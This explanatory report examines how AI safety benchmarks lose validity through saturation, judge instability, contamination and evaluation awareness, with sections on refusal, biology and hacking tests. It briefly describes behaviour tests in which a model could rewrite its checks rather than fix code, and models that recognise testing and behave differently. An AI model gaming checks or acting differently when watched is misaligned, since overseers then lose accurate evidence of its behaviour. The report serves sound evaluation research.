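# How quickly AI safety benchmarks lose validity and what keeps them informative

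## What safety benchmarks measure and what makes a score valid

A safety benchmark is a published set of tests, with a scoring rule, that measures a danger an AI model poses or a protection against that danger. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer in text and increasingly operate software for users. Companies cite benchmark scores in the documents they publish with new models, and auditors use the scores when they advise on release. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) note in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* that the scores also increasingly inform risk assessment under frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act.

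An item is one question, prompt or task in a benchmark. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as safe, unsafe, right or wrong. The score sums up the verdicts, usually as the share of items that the model passed. HarmBench, for example, is a widely used set of 400 requests for harmful help in areas from cybercrime to copyright violation. An evaluator sends each request to the model and records the response. A second language model judges each response, and the evaluator reports the share that received a given verdict. In a multiple-choice test, the judge can be a few lines of code that compare the letters the model chose with an answer key. Requests for harmful help have no answer key, so the verdict depends on the instructions that the evaluator writes for the judge.

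### Three kinds of safety benchmark

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, so a high score means more danger. It usually tests a skill that the harmful act would require. In one harmless example, the model must find the mistake, a wrong temperature, in laboratory instructions for copying a piece of DNA.

A refusal test measures whether a model declines harmful requests. An item might ask the model to write an email that impersonates the recipient's bank to obtain a password. The judge counts a refusal as a pass, and people interpret a high score as a sign that the model is safer.

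Behaviour tests measure what a model chooses to do when it could deceive, cheat or exceed its instructions. For example, an evaluator might ask a model to fix a program until it passes all its automatic checks, but leave the files for those checks editable. The judge then looks at whether the model fixed the program or rewrote the checks. The model has the skill to do either, so the item measures its choice.

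A score near 100% has opposite meanings on the first two of these. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from early 2025, reported that AI companies were relying on the argument that a model must be safe to release if it cannot do dangerous things. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told the outlet that companies implicitly used low benchmark scores in this way. The argument works only while scores stay low, because the test can no longer rule out the danger once a model answers nearly every item correctly. A high score does not establish the danger either, since building a weapon requires much more than finding errors in laboratory instructions.

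In its 2026 assessment of the model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested how well a "helpful-only" variant, a version without the usual training to refuse, could run influence campaigns. The variant scored in the range that the company associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation, and the company said the test "appears saturated". A score in that range cannot establish that the model is below the threshold, and a saturated test cannot show how far beyond it the model might be. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic still placed the related model Mythos 5 below its higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

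On a refusal test, the same ceiling looks like perfect safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that combines five sets of items. On three of the four sets that plausibly test refusal, the average pass rate across models was between 92% and 94%. These figures show only that most current models decline most of these requests as worded. They don't show whether the models would still decline if a user rephrased the request, and they are little help to a buyer choosing the safer of two models.

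### Validity, reliability and discriminative power

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Suppose a model declines 380 of 400 harmful requests. The score fully supports the statement that the model declined 95% of these items on this occasion. It gives some support to the prediction that the model will decline similar requests from ordinary users, and very little to the claim that the model is safe to release. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this account of validity to machine learning in three steps: state the intended inference, specify the conditions under which it would hold, and make the case that those conditions do hold. A benchmark can lose validity over time even if its items stay the same, because those conditions can stop holding.

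The psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues define validity more strictly. They consider a test valid only if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the results. Stewart and colleagues applied this standard to HarmBench. If a single tendency to refuse harmful requests lies behind the score, one number per AI model should be enough to predict which items it passes. They hid a fifth of the results from 81 AI models on 398 items and compared how well different statistical models predicted the hidden results. The best statistical model with one number per AI model had a prediction error of 0.322. A version with three numbers, for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, had an error of 0.258.

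Two models with equal HarmBench scores may therefore differ in what they refuse. The finding applies to this pool of models, and narrower claims, such as those about direct requests alone, could still be valid. Under either definition, the finding would be evidence against treating the total score as a measure of one trait. The definition by conclusions is more practical for tracing how benchmarks decline, because it requires an evaluator to name the claim that the score no longer supports.

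Reliability is a separate property, meaning that a test gives the same result when repeated. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models twenty times each, changing only the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Depending on the model, the response to between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and full compliance. For one of the four, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the result of the repeated runs 92.5% of the time. The exact rates may differ for the leading models, which are far larger. Changes in opposite directions also partly cancel in a total score, so the instability affects claims about single items more than the average.

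The judge is another source of instability and can change a score substantially. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one judge model score the same set of responses to the HarmBench items under twelve wordings of its instructions, all based on the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while the range for GPT-4.1 was only 2.1 percentage points. Zhang had no human verdicts to show which wording was right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 6,442 samples and found that the judges significantly overstated how often attacks on models succeed.

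A repeatable score is not necessarily valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically leaving out part of what it should measure.

A repeatable test can still lack discriminative power, the ability to show real differences between models above the noise in the scores. Khan and Hadfield-Menell took five safety benchmarks and scored the responses to each set of prompts with the judges of all five. The ForbiddenQuestions judge marked 97% of responses to its own benchmark's prompts unsafe, while the JailbreakBench judge marked about 12% of the same responses unsafe. The 13 models in the study did differ, since they included ordinary chat models and versions with their refusals deliberately removed. A judge that marks almost everything unsafe gives every model much the same score and hides nearly all of these differences, so Khan and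 Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions judge out of their model rankings.

Conversely, a benchmark can separate models cleanly on something other than safety. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier work by Ren and colleagues in which scores on many safety benchmarks rose and fell with general capability, so a model that scored as safer may simply have been more capable.

### How much noise a pass rate contains

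Discriminative power depends on how large the noise is, and for a pass rate there is a simple estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a pass rate *s* on *n* independent items it is

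standard error = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* )

For a pass rate of 95% on 400 items, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 92.9% to 97.1%.

The difference between two models' scores carries the sampling error of both. If both score near 95% on 400 items, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points. A gap must therefore reach roughly 3 points to be statistically significant, and only 5 points remain below the ceiling. A model at 95% has failed 20 items and a model at 97% has failed 12, so the 2-point gap between them is a difference of eight items. Miller recommends comparing the two models item by item, which removes the noise they share because the same items are hard for both. If their item results have a correlation of 0.5, the necessary gap falls to about 2.1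 points.

The formula gives a standard error of zero for a model that passes every item, even though the model could still fail further items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for small tests, including the Wilson interval, which still gives sensible results for scores near 0% or 100%. For 400 passes out of 400, the interval runs from 99.0% to 100%, so a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 1%. For 20 out of 20, the lower end drops to about 84%.

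Benchmark items often come in related groups, such as one request in several languages, and these provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated items. Miller found that accounting for this could triple the standard error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the American standards institute NIST, also separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from accuracy on the wider set of similar items. The simple standard error is suited to estimates of accuracy on the wider set, and it overstates the uncertainty in accuracy on the fixed items.

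The standard error is also calculated as if every verdict of the judge were correct. Zhang produced a 24-point swing by rewording the judge's instructions, so a standard error of 1.1 points is a small part of the total uncertainty. Many benchmark papers omit even the standard error. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

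### What published safety benchmarks have in common

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". The broadest survey of safety benchmarks, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), supports this. The team searched the titles and abstracts of papers from a preprint server and from major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They looked for "benchmark" together with terms such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "red teaming" (deliberately looking for ways to make a model misbehave). They kept papers in English that introduced a safety benchmark and classified them in batches. New batches stopped adding new patterns after 160 benchmarks, and the team continued to 210 as a check. Two authors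 first classified ten benchmarks independently to align their labels. The whole team then divided up the work, and a second author checked each classification.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only known risks that their builders defined in advance. Another 33 look for new forms of anticipated risks, and the remaining seven look for less familiar ones. A pass rate is the main or only measure in 166 (79%), so a mildly offensive reply and usable weapon instructions can each count as one failure. Only 72 (34%) state which risks they leave out. The review also found that 89% use a fixed set of data and 68% test single exchanges, although people hold long conversations with these systems and give them multi-step tasks.

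These counts describe how researchers design safety benchmarks, not whether any particular score is misleading. Because the review classified each benchmark only once, the counts also cannot show how fast benchmarks lose validity. The sample is also skewed. The team stopped when it no longer found new patterns, which is sensible for discovering types of problem but less reliable for estimating percentages. The search terms favour work on fairness, privacy and adversarial prompts, and would miss a dangerous-capability test whose abstract used none of those terms. The sample excludes tests that companies keep unpublished, and the counts give an obscure benchmark the same weight as HarmBench.

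The classification also involves judgement. Yu and colleagues report no figure for agreement between coders and describe their exact counts as "indicative trends". Bean and colleagues, who had 29 expert reviewers, measured agreement on a sample of 46 papers and found it was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If Yu and colleagues' coders agreed about as often, the 81% could easily be several points off, but errors of that size would not explain the imbalance.

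A well-designed benchmark can still fail after its release in four ways. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the ceiling and evaluators can no longer tell them apart. It is contaminated when training data includes its items, close variants of them or descriptions of the test. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes that it is being tested, which may change its behavior. A benchmark is obsolete when it still separates models but no longer tests the danger that matters. Saturation is visible in the scores, but the other three problems can undermine a conclusion while the scores still look informative.

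## Saturation: when the best models can no longer be told apart

Researchers disagree about when a benchmark is saturated, and their choice of definition affects how quickly benchmarks seem to saturate. Some use a fixed score. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), which collected reported scores on reasoning tests, treats a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80%. By that rule, nearly every benchmark from before 2025 was already saturated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) sets the threshold at 90%. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't show whether a test can still distinguish between models. On a test of 10,000 items, scores of 92% and 94% are more than five standard errors apart, so the test still clearly separates the two models.

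In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) instead call a benchmark saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to its ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again when a better model outscores the rest, whereas a saturated one leaves almost no room for a higher score.

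### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the definition into a number between 0 and 1, which they calculate from a public leaderboard in five steps:

1. Take the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best score, *s*₅.
2. Replace the number of items, *n*, with a smaller "effective" number, *m* = *n*^α. The default α is 0.5, which makes *m* the square root of *n*.
3. Estimate the noise in the gap between the two scores: standard error = √( *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m* ).
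4. Divide the gap by the noise: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error.
5. Calculate the index: exp(−*R*²).

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated if its index is at least 0.7. They call saturation high from 0.7 to 0.9 and very high from 0.9 upwards.

Step 2 is the unusual one. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the ordinary formula, the largest would have tiny standard errors and would almost never count as saturated. Shrinking *n* reduces this effect, but the amount of shrinkage is a choice. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 90%. The results for three values of α are:

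| α | Effective number of items | Standard error of the gap | *R* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 37.1 points | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8.3 points | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 400 | 1.9 points | 2.70 | 0.0007 |

The same scores therefore show very high saturation at α = 0 and almost none at α = 1. At the default α, the unrounded index is 0.695, which just misses the cut-off. With the ordinary standard error (α = 1), the 5-point gap is statistically significant, so by the usual test the benchmark still separates these two models.

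Some shrinkage is reasonable, because related items carry less information than independent ones. Miller found that such grouping can triple the standard error, which would justify cutting 400 items to about 44. The default cuts 400 items to 20 and 10,000 to 100, whether or not the items are related.

The cut-off of 0.7 is also a choice. It corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors, whereas the usual threshold for significance, 1.96 standard errors, corresponds to an index of only 0.02. The strict cut-off partly offsets the inflated noise, but how much depends on the size of the test. On a 10,000-item benchmark, the first and fifth models can be almost six standard errors apart by the ordinary formula while the benchmark still counts as saturated.

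Akhtar and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 mostly preserved the order of the benchmarks (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. Using the top three models instead of the top five left 48.3% in the same category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by how tightly their top scores cluster than for counting how many are saturated.

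The index also measures only half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling, whether it scores 99% or 40%. A high index shows that the scores are close together, but readers have to look at the scores themselves to tell saturation from stagnation.

### Why scores bunch together below the ceiling

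MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems and one of the study's examples, is saturated. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. LiveBench, another example, whose maintainers regularly replace its items, has an even higher index of 0.99, but it has stagnated rather than saturated because its best score is only about 79%.

Stagnation can have several causes, and each calls for a different response. For example, the models may share a limitation that a later model design overcomes. In their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a benchmark that recovered in this way. Its maintainers did not need to replace it.

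Faulty items can also hold scores down. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix problems in real software, and automatic checks test whether each fix works. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often fail have checks that reject correct solutions. Even a perfectly competent model would score below 100% on such a benchmark and would seem to have stopped improving. The maintainers need to repair the faulty items before anyone can interpret the plateau.

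A third possibility is that the task has no single right answer. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the correct output that the prompt resolves. A complete arithmetic problem resolves all of that uncertainty. A request for a good short story leaves some of it unresolved because readers differ in what they consider good, and improving the model doesn't change that. Missing background information also lowers the ceiling, but the person asking could supply it.

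Majumdar applied the saturation index to four kinds of benchmark. Nearly all the writing benchmarks had a high index, and most of those had top scores well below the maximum. Every mathematics benchmark with a high index had a near-perfect top score. This pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that the writing scores have reached a permanent limit, because a temporary plateau would produce the same index. A refusal test could have a similar limit if it includes borderline requests and careful people disagree about whether the model should help with them.

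### The study of 60 benchmarks

To find out which benchmarks saturate, Akhtar and colleagues began with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that major developers published with their models between January 2022 and November 2025. The developers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The team kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, clear scoring and current leaderboards. They added two more from a search of highly cited papers, then searched further to fill gaps in categories such as multilingual tests and tests whose items follow a template.

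Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of the 60 benchmarks, including age, number of items, languages, answer format, construction method and top five scores. A second person reviewed each record, and the team then checked the records for consistency across benchmarks.

At the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%) had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. The 48% applies only to this collection, because a benchmark that saturated within a few months might never have appeared in five reports, and the team chose some of the others to fill categories. The study also compares benchmarks of different ages at roughly one time, so it doesn't measure how long any of them took to saturate.

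#### Age and size

Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. These two groups each contain roughly twenty benchmarks, so the difference between the percentages amounts to two or three benchmarks. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest. The trend with age was not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* treats it as suggestive rather than as evidence of a "benchmark-aging law".

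Akhtar and colleagues give age more weight because of a second analysis, a regression that considers the recorded properties together. In it, age and the number of items had the most consistent associations with the index. The regression accounts for about 88% of the variation in the index across the 60 benchmarks the team used to build it. With so many properties and so few benchmarks, this close fit is weak evidence that the pattern would hold for other benchmarks.

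The team attributes the effect of age to developers repeatedly optimizing their models against a fixed benchmark. The data fit this explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that older benchmarks contain easier items because their builders wrote them for weaker models. Popularity seems to matter less than age. Once the team accounted for age, neither citations nor the number of appearances in developers' reports was significantly associated with saturation.

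Larger tests had lower indices, partly because of the formula. If the 400-item benchmark in the worked example had 1,600 items and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.70 to 0.48. Using more items is still good advice, because a larger test can detect smaller differences. But the study can't show that larger tests also keep the models' underlying abilities from converging.

#### Private sets, answer formats and construction

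The most quoted result from Akhtar and colleagues is that they found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose items developers and the public cannot see. They advise benchmark builders not to rely on secrecy alone. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the difference would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance on a simple count. With an overall saturation rate of 48%, four benchmarks chosen at random would all escape saturation about 7% of the time.

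The makeup of this small group also depends on how the team classifies each benchmark. An earlier version of the paper by Akhtar and colleagues counted eight private benchmarks instead of four. The result is evidence against the idea that secrecy always prevents saturation, but it gives little information about whether secrecy slows saturation, and none about whether private items protect against contamination, which is their main purpose.

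The comparison of answer formats uses more data. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, and 31 that require the model to write its own answer. The two groups were of similar age, so age is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. The difference between 14 benchmarks with templated items and 46 without was not significant (*p* = 0.10), but with groups of this size, a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

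Multilingual benchmarks were saturated less often than English-only ones, but Akhtar and colleagues attribute most of the difference to age, as the multilingual benchmarks were 16 months younger on average. Age also confounds the comparison for benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or contamination. These were saturated more often than the others, but they were almost 21 months older, so people had had more time to find their faults.

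Expert curation was the only design choice that seemed to limit saturation. Experts wrote or selected the items in 24 benchmarks, and crowd workers produced those in 18. The rest combined human and automatic methods or were fully synthetic. The crowdsourced benchmarks were older, which explains some of their higher saturation, but Akhtar and colleagues report that expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated even at comparable ages. They name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, as benchmarks that have lasted.

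The evidence for this result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. It consists of a plot of saturation against age and a few examples, with no estimate of the size of the effect. Experts may also write harder items, in which case difficulty would explain why their benchmarks last longer, and a builder could make items harder in other ways.

### How far the results apply to safety benchmarks

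Of the 60 benchmarks, only AIR-Bench, which takes its risk categories from regulations and policies, is clearly a safety benchmark. TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions test whether models repeat common human falsehoods, is a borderline case. Its index of 0.55 indicates moderate saturation. Nearly all the others test abilities such as reading, reasoning, mathematics, translation and programming.

The selection rules help explain this. To be included, a benchmark needed a public leaderboard and repeated use by several developers, but many safety tests are unpublished or specific to one company. The study therefore can't establish what share of safety benchmarks is saturated, or whether they saturate faster than other tests.

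The HELM Safety leaderboard provides more direct evidence. Stewart and colleagues judged that three of its four sets that might measure refusal were saturated. They warn that an overall safety score can hide this problem. If three sets add almost the same amount to every model's average, the remaining sets produce most of the differences between models, and a reader may mistake these for differences in general safety.

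The reasoning behind the index applies to any pass rate, including those on safety benchmarks, but its estimate of noise is less suitable for refusal tests because it leaves out errors by the judge. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that scores from a judge need their own estimate of uncertainty. Two models' refusal scores may look clearly different by the index only because the judge handles each model's style of answer differently.

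A larger problem is that the index compares the top five models with each other, while many safety decisions compare one model with a fixed limit. On a 400-item dangerous-capability test, for example, the best model might score 20% and the fifth-best 19%. The index would be 0.99, which would put the benchmark in the highest saturation category. But if the items are valid, the test still supports the conclusion that all five models lack most of the skill. It would stop supporting that conclusion only as scores rose towards the level at which the danger becomes plausible, and by then the models might well be easier to tell apart.

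The models that most concern a regulator are usually the ones that score lowest on a refusal test. A test that cannot rank the five most cautious models may still identify one that helps with half of the harmful requests. *EvalSafetyGap* makes a similar point about saturated benchmarks in general, which can still serve as a coarse filter after they stop being useful for fine comparisons.

### Harmless and harmful saturation

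Akhtar and colleagues treat saturation as neutral in itself. If a valid test covers a well-defined task and every leading model has mastered that task, the bunched scores are accurate because there is no difference left to find. The mastered skill may still be dangerous, in which case the test has correctly shown that every leading model has it.

Saturation is harmful when models still differ in ways that matter but the benchmark no longer shows it. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) provides an example from outside safety. It tested how well 41 openly available models could identify what a user wanted from a short request. On SNIPS, a benchmark with only seven possible answers, 32 of the models scored above 80%. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4%, but its aggregate score across the study's benchmarks was only 0.208. On Powerplay11, a harder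 benchmark for the same task, the best model scored 53.7%. A developer who relied on SNIPS could have chosen a model that performs very badly on most other requests.

A refusal test can reach harmful saturation simply because it has too few items. Suppose one model wrongly helps with 1% of harmful requests and another with 0.5%. The first fails twice as often, which could matter a great deal across millions of conversations. On a 400-item test, though, the models would be expected to fail four times and twice, respectively, a difference that chance could easily produce. By the standard formula, a gap of this size becomes statistically significant only with about 2,300 independent items.

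Adding more items won't reveal a difference between models if it lies in a kind of request that the benchmark leaves out. For example, two models may both refuse every direct request while only one refuses the same requests inside a longer story. To distinguish harmless from harmful saturation, an evaluator needs evidence beyond the saturated score, such as harder items from the same area or separate results for each type of request. If the models score differently on these, the original scores missed a difference between them. If they still score alike on several demanding tests, mastery is the more likely explanation.

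Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most harmful on benchmarks with known validity problems, because it makes people falsely confident that a question about the models is settled. This risk is greatest for refusal tests, where a high score looks reassuring.

### When an informative lifetime ends

The informative lifetime of a benchmark is the time from its release until it stops supporting the conclusion it was built for. Three events can mark the end.

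A benchmark may be considered saturated once a model matches human experts, or people in general if the test has no expert baseline. SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks and one of the 60 benchmarks in the study, reached this point within 18 months of its release, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026). Akhtar and colleagues reject this criterion for their purposes because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and a benchmark can still separate models that are all better than people. The criterion suits dangerous-capability tests better, because once a model matches an expert, a company can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, even if the test still ranks models well.

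A benchmark's lifetime may instead end when the top models become indistinguishable. This is the natural end point for someone choosing between leading models. Identifying it requires a statistical rule, and different rules give different dates. For robot-control programs, *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the best program is expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of the tasks. By this rule, benchmarks that were hard at release lasted between 7 and 21 months, although a program that meets the rule could still fail many of its attempts.

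Finally, users may declare that the test no longer supports their decisions, as Anthropic did with its test of influence campaigns. This end point is closest to a safety benchmark's purpose, but it depends on people noticing the problem and reporting it. It is harder to interpret when developers stop reporting a score without saying why. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers of recent leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, no longer report scores on MATH-500 or on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The paper warns that a developer may omit a score because of cost or marketing, so a missing score doesn't prove saturation.

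GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from November 2023, shows how much the choice matters. The best model in the original paper, GPT-4, scored 38.8%. In data Akhtar and colleagues collected up to about November 2025, the top five scores on GPQA's "Diamond" subset ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%. They list 564 items, which gives a default index of 0.80, so the informative lifetime ended within about 24 months. The Diamond subset is usually given as 198 items, which would raise the index to 0.88.

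With α = 1, the same scores give an index of 0.005 for 564 items or 0.16 for 198. Both are far below the cut-off, so the benchmark's lifetime had not ended by this version of the rule. The fixed lines also give conflicting results, since the best score had passed 80% but not 90%.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and uses GPQA, called the benchmark "clearly saturated" on May 5, 2026, in its newsletter *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), though it credited GPQA with "remarkable staying power". Measured to that date, GPQA lasted about 29 months, five months longer than by the default index. The gap may be larger, because the index comes from a single snapshot and the top scores could have bunched together well before November 2025.

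## How long tests of dangerous capabilities last

Anthropic and OpenAI both used GPQA to judge biological risk, Transformer reported, although it was not intended as a safety test. A benchmark used this way has to support the conclusion that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

### What a low score can rule out

A test shows that a model cannot carry out a harmful act if two premises are true: anyone able to carry out the act could also pass the test, and the model cannot pass it. In November 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published a template for such "inability" arguments about hacking.

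A pass supports no equally firm conclusion, because harmless models may pass too. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much a pass is worth as evidence:

odds of danger after a pass = odds before × P(pass if dangerous) / P(pass if harmless)

In a hypothetical test that every dangerous model passes, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 20 if only 5% of harmless models also pass. If 95% of harmless models pass, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.05, so the evaluator learns almost nothing. A failure would still rule out the danger, but by then hardly any new models fail.

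A failure also shows only what a model can't do with the tools and budget the evaluator allowed. RAND, an American research institute, gave people a set of hacking puzzles, eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, and they almost never solved the harder ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, which lets a model operate a computer largely by itself. It solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The models were also newer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the tool. Either way, the 2025 failures ruled out the danger for only about eight months.

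At the next stage, the developer can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that its coming model Astra had reached the highest hacking threshold in its safety framework. It had placed earlier models one level lower. The statement reflected missing evidence, and OpenAI needed further work to establish that Astra met the threshold. It reached that conclusion in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), based partly on expert-led assessments in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks on them.

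A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability when its task is nearly the same as the harmful act. Most biology tests use tasks that are much less similar to the harmful act.

### Biology: what written tests can still show

LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, appeared in July 2024. By September, according to Transformer, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the part about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. In 2025 Anthropic used LAB-Bench alongside other biology evaluations, including expert red teaming and trials of how much a model helps people acquire a weapon. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the combined results could not rule out a dangerous level of help from Claude Opus 4, and the company released the model with stricter safeguards.

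WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and digital weapons, was a weak measure of dangerous capabilities from the start. "The WMDP Benchmark", the paper that introduced it in March 2024, reported that GPT-4 already answered about 82% of the biology questions correctly. WMDP can still be used to check whether a developer has removed such knowledge from a model. Each question has four options, so a model without the knowledge should score near 25%, and high scores by ordinary models don't interfere with that check.

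The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. According to the April 2025 paper that introduced it, expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. o3 therefore already outperformed the experts when the test was released, but the test could still compare stronger models because more than half of the scale lay above o3's score.

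Developers sometimes use only part of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the 172 questions that require images and warns against treating its result as a score on the full benchmark. With the remaining 107 questions, two models that score near 50% must differ by about 13 points before the gap is statistically significant. The report says the questions cover practical knowledge with possible harmful uses but no explicitly hazardous material. Even a perfect score would therefore not show whether a model can help with the dangerous steps themselves.

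In 2026 Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, so tests of ordinary laboratory knowledge no longer help classify these models. Tests now need to establish whether they reach CB-2.

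Anthropic answers no, with decreasing confidence. It called its verdict on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones and added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Opus 5, it judged that the risk was no higher than that of Mythos 5. Such a comparison is quick, but it carries over any error in the earlier verdict. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic held its judgment "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, highlights how much that judgment depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test known to the reviewers dated from May 2026.

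### Why a passed test need not help a novice

In a biology test, the model answers an expert's questions. A novice using the model has to know what to ask, recognize wrong answers, and carry out the work by hand. Some of that work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomized trial of whether language models help novices do biology in a physical laboratory. Participants attempted a series of tasks modelled on reverse genetics, a technique for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with or without access to the models. Access did not improve completion of three linked tasks, which was the main outcome, fixed in advance.

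Few people in either group completed all three, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Exploratory analyses did find one, as participants with models started tasks more readily and got further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits the idea that demonstration teaches manual skills better than text. The researchers consider it possible that benchmarks overstate how useful a model is to an untrained person, that the participants needed more training in using the models, or both.

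*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) involved no laboratory work. Ten people without a scientific background worked on written and multiple-choice items over two months, and 47 with scientific or technical training did longer programming tasks. The items came from benchmarks including LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. This design can test whether a novice gets the right answer with a model's help, but not whether the novice could then act on it. In a group of ten, one unusually able participant can also shift the result noticeably.

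These trials resemble the real danger more closely than any question set does, but they are slow. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025 and was published in February 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5 four months later, and the trial cannot rule out that this model would help, because its participants never used it. RAND's hacking trial became outdated in the same way. It found no statistically significant benefit from AI, but AI agents later solved the puzzles. In biology, someone still has to do the physical work, whereas a hacking agent can both plan an attack and carry it out by itself.

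### From hacking puzzles to simulated networks

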